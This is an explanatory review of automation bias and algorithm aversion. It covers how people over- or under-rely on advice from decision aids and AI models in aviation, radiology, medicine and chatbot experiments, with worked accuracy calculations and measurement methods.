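# Automation bias and over-reliance on algorithmic advice: effects on decisions, developers and social welfare

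## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for that evidence. It arises when people work with a decision aid, an algorithm that gives a prediction or recommendation while a person makes the final decision. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. Or a program estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, and a judge decides on bail. The user is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision, and the developer is the firm that builds and sells the aid.

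An algorithm that gives advice affects outcomes only through what people do with the advice, while one that acts autonomously affects them directly. A spam filter moves messages itself, so its error rate is the system's error rate. People who use an aid that is right 90% of the time may be right more often than that, or less often than they would be with no aid at all. The distinction between advising and acting is not sharp in practice, because a caseworker who approves every recommendation unread formally makes the decision, but the result is the same as if the office had automated it.

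### Cockpits and control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the human monitor of an automated system has "an impossible task". The paper discussed chemical plants and similar process industries, with examples from flight decks. Companies had installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, and then told the operator to watch it and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought this unworkable for several reasons. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill decays without practice, so the operator is rusty in an emergency, when the job needs more skill than usual. And a computer may weigh more factors, faster, than any person can follow. If managers brought it in because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the human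 should overrule it. Most of the paper concerns machines that act, but this last argument also applies to advice. A radiologist who must check software that outperforms radiologists is in much the same position.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). The term describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Mosier and Skitka suggested that people might do this to save mental effort, because they see the computer as an authority, or because they leave responsibility to it, as members of a group do with one another. These explanations predict similar mistakes but describe different people. Someone who is saving effort, for example, may know that the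 aid is fallible.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They said disuse often results from false alarms. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people working with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

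### Errors, beliefs and behaviour

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, in 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and selected the first beacon on the resulting list. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a mountain. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka uses the same division and adds that a commission error can happen even when other sources in plain view contradict the advice.

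Neither kind of error reveals what the user believed. Over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas overconfidence in the aid is the belief that it is correct more often than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction and treats trust as a separate psychological state that only partly determines what people do.

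People can over-rely on an aid even when they underrate it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students guessed that an aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet on average they obeyed 3.92 of the six directives that their instruments contradicted. A user can also overrate an aid without over-relying on it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 90% of the time, which she believes is infallible. She follows it every time, and if she has no means of telling its good advice from its bad, that is the best she can do.

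This matters for remedies, since publishing an aid's true accuracy will not help users who already know it and follow bad advice anyway. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They argue that it suggests a cause and so leads organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address everything that can produce such errors. The word is too well established to drop, but it is best read as describing what users do without implying why.

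### Why agreement proves so little

Over-reliance means following advice in cases where the user would have done better not to. Under-reliance means rejecting advice in cases where she would have done better to follow it. When a decision has two options, such as recalling a patient or not, there are four cases:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision (appropriate reliance) | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
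| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision (appropriate self-reliance) |

A hospital or court that wants to know how its staff use an aid usually has only one measure, the share of final decisions that match the advice. That share combines the good and bad outcomes in the left-hand column, and it also includes cases in which staff reached the same answer without relying on the aid. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Even if the doctor never opens the software, the two will agree in 74% of cases (both right in 72% and both wrong in 2%). If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree in more than 90% of cases without the doctor seeing the advice.

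Experimenters partly avoid this problem by asking for an answer, showing the advice, then asking again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used this two-step design. It lets researchers calculate a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the aid's answer. This measures reliance more closely than agreement does, but a switch can be right or wrong, so researchers also sort the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes. A user who starts out wrong and gets right advice can adopt it or keep the wrong answer. A user who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep the right answer or switch to the wrong one, and only the last of these counts as over-reliance.

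Two ratios summarise these outcomes, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the user corrects ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the user keeps ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Researchers have not settled on this method. When a user's first answer is wrong and the aid gives the same wrong answer, the older approach counts her as over-reliant if she keeps it. The newer approach excludes the case because the advice did not change her answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used each approach and two that used a third, so two papers can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. Asking for a first answer may also change how much people rely on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues found more over-reliance than under-reliance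 among students who saw the advice before answering, and the opposite in studies that showed it afterwards, although the two sets of studies measured reliance differently.

People can also follow advice equally often but differ in which advice they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the user follows the recommendation. It distinguishes the loss caused by following recommendations too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good ones from bad. For example, if an aid is right in 90 of 100 two-option cases, a user who rejects only the ten bad recommendations gets every case right. Another user who also follows the aid 90 times, but chooses the ten rejections at random, can expect to get 82 right, fewer than the 90 they would get by always following it.

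All of these measures need a discrete piece of advice and a known right answer, and conversations with a chatbot often have neither. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may adopt a chatbot's framing while rejecting its conclusion, or accept half of a partly correct answer, and that the influence builds up over many turns. They suggest measuring how far a user's draft moves towards the system's text and, where no correct answer exists, whether the user achieved their goal. The precise numbers in this field therefore come mostly from simpler tasks than those people now use language models for. They also come mostly from laypeople, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

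### A worked example

What an employer or a patient mostly cares about is assisted accuracy: how often the user is right when she has the aid, as opposed to the user alone or the aid alone. If *q* is the aid's accuracy, then

assisted accuracy = *q* × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when the advice is wrong).

A user who is right 80% of the time on her own might be right 97% of the time when given right advice and 30% of the time when given wrong advice. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy is 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 30% = 90.3%. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, it is 76.9%, which is better than the aid's but worse than her own. She does as well with the aid as without it when the aid's accuracy, *q*, is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.97 − 0.30), or about 0.75.

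Counting cases under three assumptions shows where the difference comes from: the decision has two options, she is equally accurate on the cases the aid gets right and the ones it gets wrong, and she changes her answer only when the aid contradicts it.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She would be right alone | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers she corrects on good advice | 153 of 180 | 119 of 140 |
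| Right answers she gives up for bad advice | 50 of 80 | 150 of 240 |
| She is right with the aid | 903 | 769 |
| Her final answer matches the aid's | 943 | 889 |

In both columns, she accepts 85% of the good corrections and rejects 37.5% of the bad ones. As a result, she makes 103 more correct decisions with the first aid and 31 fewer with the second. Her agreement rate is high with both, so a manager who saw only the bottom row could not tell that the second aid was making her decisions worse. Even the two refined ratios do not show whether an aid helps, because they leave out how often it is right.

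More checking would lower the break-even point. If she were right 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, and no worse than before when it was right, an aid that was at least about 64% accurate would help her, so the 70% aid would become worth having. But checking takes effort, meaning the attention a user gives to verifying advice or adding her own judgment.

The assumption that the user is equally good at both sorts of case is a simplification, because a doctor and a program that read the same scan will often misjudge the same patients. The overlap between a user and an aid is the share of the aid's evidence that the user already has. If she treats the advice as independent of her own evidence despite this overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

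### Who bears the cost, and three views of reliance

Bad advice often harms someone other than the person who follows it. External harm is damage that falls on a third party, such as a patient or a defendant, rather than on the user or the developer. Social cost is the sum of the expected losses from wrong decisions, the cost of making the aid accurate, and the cost of checking effort. An aid can therefore lower social cost without improving accuracy if it saves enough checking effort. The liability share is the fraction of the damage that the law makes the user pay, and the developer pays the rest. With a liability share of 30%, a mistake that does $100,000 of damage costs the user $30,000 and the developer $70,000.

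Researchers disagree about whether people more often rely on decision aids too much or too little. One view is that people check the advice too little because they believe it is more accurate than it is. Another is that people use good advice too little, because they overrate their own judgement or lose patience with an aid after seeing it make a mistake. A third view is that heavy reliance saves effort, and that a user who knows the aid makes mistakes may still be right to let some through when the effort of finding them would outweigh the harm they cause.

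With the better aid, the user in the example gave up 50 right answers because of bad advice and rejected 27 good corrections, so each side can cite her results. To do better on either count, she would have had to look harder at all 260 cases in which the aid contradicted her, because nothing showed which ones it had wrong.

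## The view that people trust decision aids too much

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, think that most users of decision aids check the advice too little because they expect it to be right. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which they make some of the advice wrong and count how many people notice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) was a model for later studies. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them when something needed attention. Students with only the gauges did better on the monitoring task than those who also had the computer. Those with the computer missed events it did not flag, and they followed its instructions even when accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

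Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed such results to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever seems to need it least, such as an aid that has worked well so far. They argued that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions prevent it. Later experiments have tested the idea on radiologists, doctors with training in AI, and people with money at stake.

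### Radiologists and doctors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing breast images. A program showed a suggested category for each mammogram. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, but the radiologists thought they came from a new AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

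| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the program's suggestions were right, so experience made a difference only when they were wrong. Even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice would usually mean extra tests for a healthy woman.

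The middle column also shows some under-reliance, since the radiologists chose a wrong category in about a fifth of cases even though the right one was on the screen.

These figures compare images shown with right advice and images shown with wrong advice. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared either with images read without the program. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm done by wrong ones.

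A smaller experiment, described in Sánchez's (2026) critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases unaided, so they missed many cancers that they had the skill to find. The test set contained far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see, and only ten readers took part, but the experiment comes close to measuring omission errors directly.

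In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

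Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points.

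The trial shows that these physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after taking the course. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a defined task, as one does with a calculator. Their participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an on-screen chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

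In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A better measure is accuracy over all the puzzles, which was 45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14.

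People with the chatbot were also more confident (77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change the behaviour. A 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy by similar amounts with and without the chatbot, and there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Payment and feedback had a larger effect. In an experiment with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other half. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. Even so, they followed wrong advice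 more often than they rejected it. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which caused the improvement.

In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. This is a correlation, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways, but the human-factors view that belief causes over-reliance predicts it.

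### The disappearance of "I don't know"

In most of these tasks the participants had to give an answer. In real work people can often order a further test, ask a colleague or admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

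| Share of questions that people declined to answer | No aid | Aid | No aid, money at stake | Aid, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored replies, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Stored replies, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Stored replies, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Stored replies, shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

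The pattern held whether people asked for the advice or just saw it. Without money at stake, they got 27.5% of the questions right without an aid and 9.2% with one. If the advice had only filled gaps in their knowledge, the number of right answers would not have fallen, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

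Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the aid. In the experiment with reminders, people with the aid were right 16% of the time, declined 8% of the time and were wrong 76% of the time. People without it were right 27% of the time and declined 41% of the time. At those rates, a participant loses about 36 cents over the six questions with the aid and about 3 cents without it.

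When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who took the chatbot's advice therefore behaved as if it was right more than half the time. That is a reasonable belief about chatbots in general, and when Marcoccia and colleagues tried some stronger models on the same questions, those models were frequently right on all but the hardest. But the belief was badly wrong about this chatbot on these questions, and participants got no feedback that would have shown them this. The experiment clearly shows overconfidence in an aid, but the researchers produced it by picking questions on which a normal expectation would fail.

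### Why people might stop checking

Reduced attention has the most direct support. In the experiment with ten screening readers, researchers tracked the readers' eyes and found that when the AI had missed a cancer, their gaze settled on the images less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. RSNA reports that the radiologists in Dratsch's study also read faster as the session went on, though people speed up at most tasks with practice.

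A good early record may also lead people to trust an aid too much. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to check later ones less carefully. But every radiologist saw those ten, and there was no comparison group that saw mistakes early on, so we can't tell how much the good start contributed.

The evidence on what happens after trust has formed is a little clearer. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI classified patients wrongly and physicians had information they could have used to override it. The physicians trusted the classifications anyway. In one experiment, they did not notice that the treatment was completely ineffective. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, improved when they saw on screen after each puzzle whether they were right. Clear, immediate feedback may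 correct people when evidence they have to piece together does not. Such feedback is not always available in practice, since a radiologist who misses a tumour may find out years later or never.

Many researchers also blame fluent wording. They argue that readers mistake a chatbot's smooth, assured prose for knowledge and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Marcoccia and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. It is plausible but has little evidence so far, and Sánchez found no study that tested whether fluency makes automation bias more likely. Automation bias can certainly occur without fluent wording. Dratsch's program gave radiologists a category and a coloured map of the image, with no persuasive prose, and they still made errors by following it.

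Automation bias may be partly a general tendency to follow advice from any source people respect, rather than something specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. In practice, though, a mistaken program can mislead more people than a mistaken colleague because it can affect every hospital that uses it.

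The last mechanism is that agreement with an aid may make people too confident. Suppose a radiologist leans towards calling a scan clear and the program agrees. She treats this as a second opinion and moves on. If both overlooked the same faint shadow, the agreement gave her almost no information. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and counting changed answers misses the harm it does because she never changes hers. Experiments are consistent with this mechanism but don't confirm it. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, both found higher confidence among people with an aid, but neither team asked for an answer before showing the advice, so they could not tell whether agreement raised confidence.

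If misplaced belief is a large part of the problem, better information about the aid should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who received flawed recommendations for three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on three other models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light did more than correct a general belief, since it pointed to the particular cases that needed checking. The other common remedies, explanations and forced reflection, change how much effort checking takes.

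### The objection about planted errors

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the aid would be wrong. It was wrong 30% of the time in Dratsch's main set of mammograms, half the time for the physicians given flawed advice in Qazi's trial, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and almost 100% of the time in the film questions. Sánchez objects that Dratsch's error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, which is only one term in the formula for assisted accuracy.

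Shaw and Nave measured enough to fill in the remaining values. The last column below shows the break-even calculation from the previous section, using their results.

| Participants | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with chatbot | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 31% |
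| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 53% |

The best-known recent demonstration of over-reliance used a chatbot that was wrong half the time, yet most participants solved more puzzles correctly with it than without it. Only those who received payment and feedback did not improve, because they did so much better alone that the chatbot added little. The break-even figures assume that people would treat a more or less accurate chatbot the same way, which is doubtful for very accurate or very inaccurate ones. Shaw does not regard deference as a mistake in general. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that AI can improve judgment in many settings.

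These puzzles favour an aid more than most tasks do, because people find them hard. Professionals are more often right on their own, so good advice can improve their accuracy less and bad advice can reduce it more. McKnight's Senior Living reported a study in which clinicians working alone got 73.0% of diagnoses right. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a model that researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, a hospital's clinicians would diagnose more accurately without a model if it behaved like the biased one in more than about a fifth of cases.

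This objection applies less to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers planted no errors. They gave 28 pathology experts a model that estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The model was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the others, partly because it had been trained on only one of the three collections the images came from. The experts estimated the percentage for every image without the model and then, two weeks later, with it. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

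The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the model's side of that line. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports those 38 as a 7% "automation bias rate". That is a share of all the aided estimates, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the model was wrong. But people do not repeat an estimate exactly after two weeks, so some of the 38 would probably have changed sides without advice.

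Yet the experts' average error fell when they had the model, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts who reversed their judgment with the model, however, were more often harmed than helped. Wrong reversals were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition, but their average error was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

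Those who hold the human-factors view have two replies to the objection. The first is that decision aids in real use can have high error rates without anyone knowing. Sánchez's own review includes a sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model turned out to miss two thirds of sepsis cases. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had a more accurate aid.

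The other reply is that users are least ready to catch rare errors. Someone who sees a bad suggestion every three or four cases has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in several hundred. This follows from the attention account and from Bainbridge's point about uneventful displays. If it is right, experiments with many planted errors understate the share of errors people would miss in ordinary use. None of the recent experiments described here varied the error rate to test this.

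Even if the reply is correct, a more accurate aid can still lead to fewer errors. Out of 1,000 mammograms, a program that is wrong 30% of the time gives 300 bad suggestions, and Dratsch's inexperienced readers would go wrong on about 240 of them. A program that is wrong 1% of the time gives ten. In the extreme case, where the radiologist catches none of these, she makes ten errors from bad advice instead of 240. Falling vigilance can make each bad suggestion more likely to cause an error, but the number of these errors cannot exceed the number of bad suggestions.

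When a program rarely makes errors, we can be less sure that a person will catch them. A hospital that buys the better program because a radiologist checks every result may be paying for a check that finds almost nothing. The ten errors may also differ in kind from those she used to make. Missing large tumours that she would have seen at once on her own could do more harm than misjudging a greater number of borderline cases, as she did before.

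## The view that people use good advice too little

In the earlier worked example, the aid that was right 90% of the time contradicted its user in 260 of 1,000 cases and was right in 180 of those 260. Some psychologists and economists think cases like those 180 matter most. Algorithms are often more accurate than the people they advise, so on this view people lose more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

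In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human forecasters. In a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite both results and ask why people so often choose the human forecaster anyway.

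### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues studied it in five experiments. In three of them, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how MBA students had ranked among their classmates. Before the main task, participants saw the model's results on 15 students, their own results, both or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. In the other two experiments, participants estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

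The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five experiments. Human forecasters' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Most of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. Even among these people, willingness to bet on the model fell by a statistically significant amount in three of the four experiments that tested for it.

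Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. It missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average, and the instructions had called it sophisticated, so participants may have expected better. But their own forecasts missed by about 27 points, and seeing those misses did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, people who had seen the model's record rated it about as highly as themselves, and most of them chose to rely on their own forecasts. Those who did earned about 40 cents less than the $1.78 bonus they would have averaged with the model.

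Vanity does not fully explain the result. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's record still made them less likely to choose the model's. But they chose the model's more often than participants in the first experiment, who were choosing between the model's forecasts and their own.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly. Restricting them to small changes limits the damage they can do to a good forecast.

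### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which counts as giving it a weight of 0.5. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, everyone saw the same advice, which was one pound off the true figure. People gave it an average weight of 0.45 when the label said it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when the label said it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions and for guesses about who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers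 to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and they predicted, on average, that people would prefer the human advice.

The two papers differ in what participants knew and what they compared. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's record either preferred it or were roughly indifferent, so the papers agree on this point. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants compared a model with themselves. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing participants anyone's record. They found that 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment.

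People can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still use them too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. According to the researchers, these participants should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's estimate, giving it a weight of 1, but they gave it a weight of 0.34. Other participants saw advice from one randomly chosen person and gave it a weight of about 0.25, when they should have given it about 0.5. Participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but the gap between actual and ideal weight was larger for the algorithm.

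Expertise made people use advice even less. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 laypeople. The professionals discounted all advice heavily, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's.

More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people often reject correct AI advice. On an identification task, members of the public did so at a rate of 45.1%, and participants from West Point, the US military academy, did so at a rate of 44.4%. Both groups did this more often than they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The paper calls every such rejection algorithm aversion, but some of these people may just have been sure of their first answer.

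Resistance can also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether they had learned that the software was good or had stopped checking it.

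### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how professionals weigh an algorithm's advice. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, a radiologist estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covered two broad categories, airspace opacity (an unusually dense area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

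The experiment separately varied whether radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most of the radiologists read 60 different patients, 15 under each of the four combinations. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. A last group of 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeat readings let the researchers see how the AI's probabilities changed a particular radiologist's view of a particular patient.

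X-rays rarely come with a definitive answer, so five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital assessed every patient. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with their average opinion.

The AI separated patients with and without an abnormality better than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between those and their own shrank by 18.3%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A decision-maker who combined both sources in the best way would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

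Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing improvement with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds from her own reading).

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The model that best fitted the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, which means they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its face value and their own reading almost its full value. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimate that people answering questions with a chatbot also give its advice about a quarter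 of the due weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The correct probability is then 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. With the estimated weights, she arrives at about 38%. If she orders follow-up only above 50%, she sends the patient home without it.

The radiologists do not seem to have underused the AI because they thought poorly of it. Before starting, they saw its performance figures and 50 examples of its output, and in a survey afterwards only 16% called it inaccurate. Skitka's students also used an aid in a way that did not match their opinion of it, following its advice even though they underrated it. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

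The reasons people underuse good advice may differ between professions. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described a separate experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true, mainly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists assessed their own readings about accurately but gave too little weight to the AI's. Publishing the AI's accuracy would not correct the fact-checkers' mistake, because they misjudged their own information.

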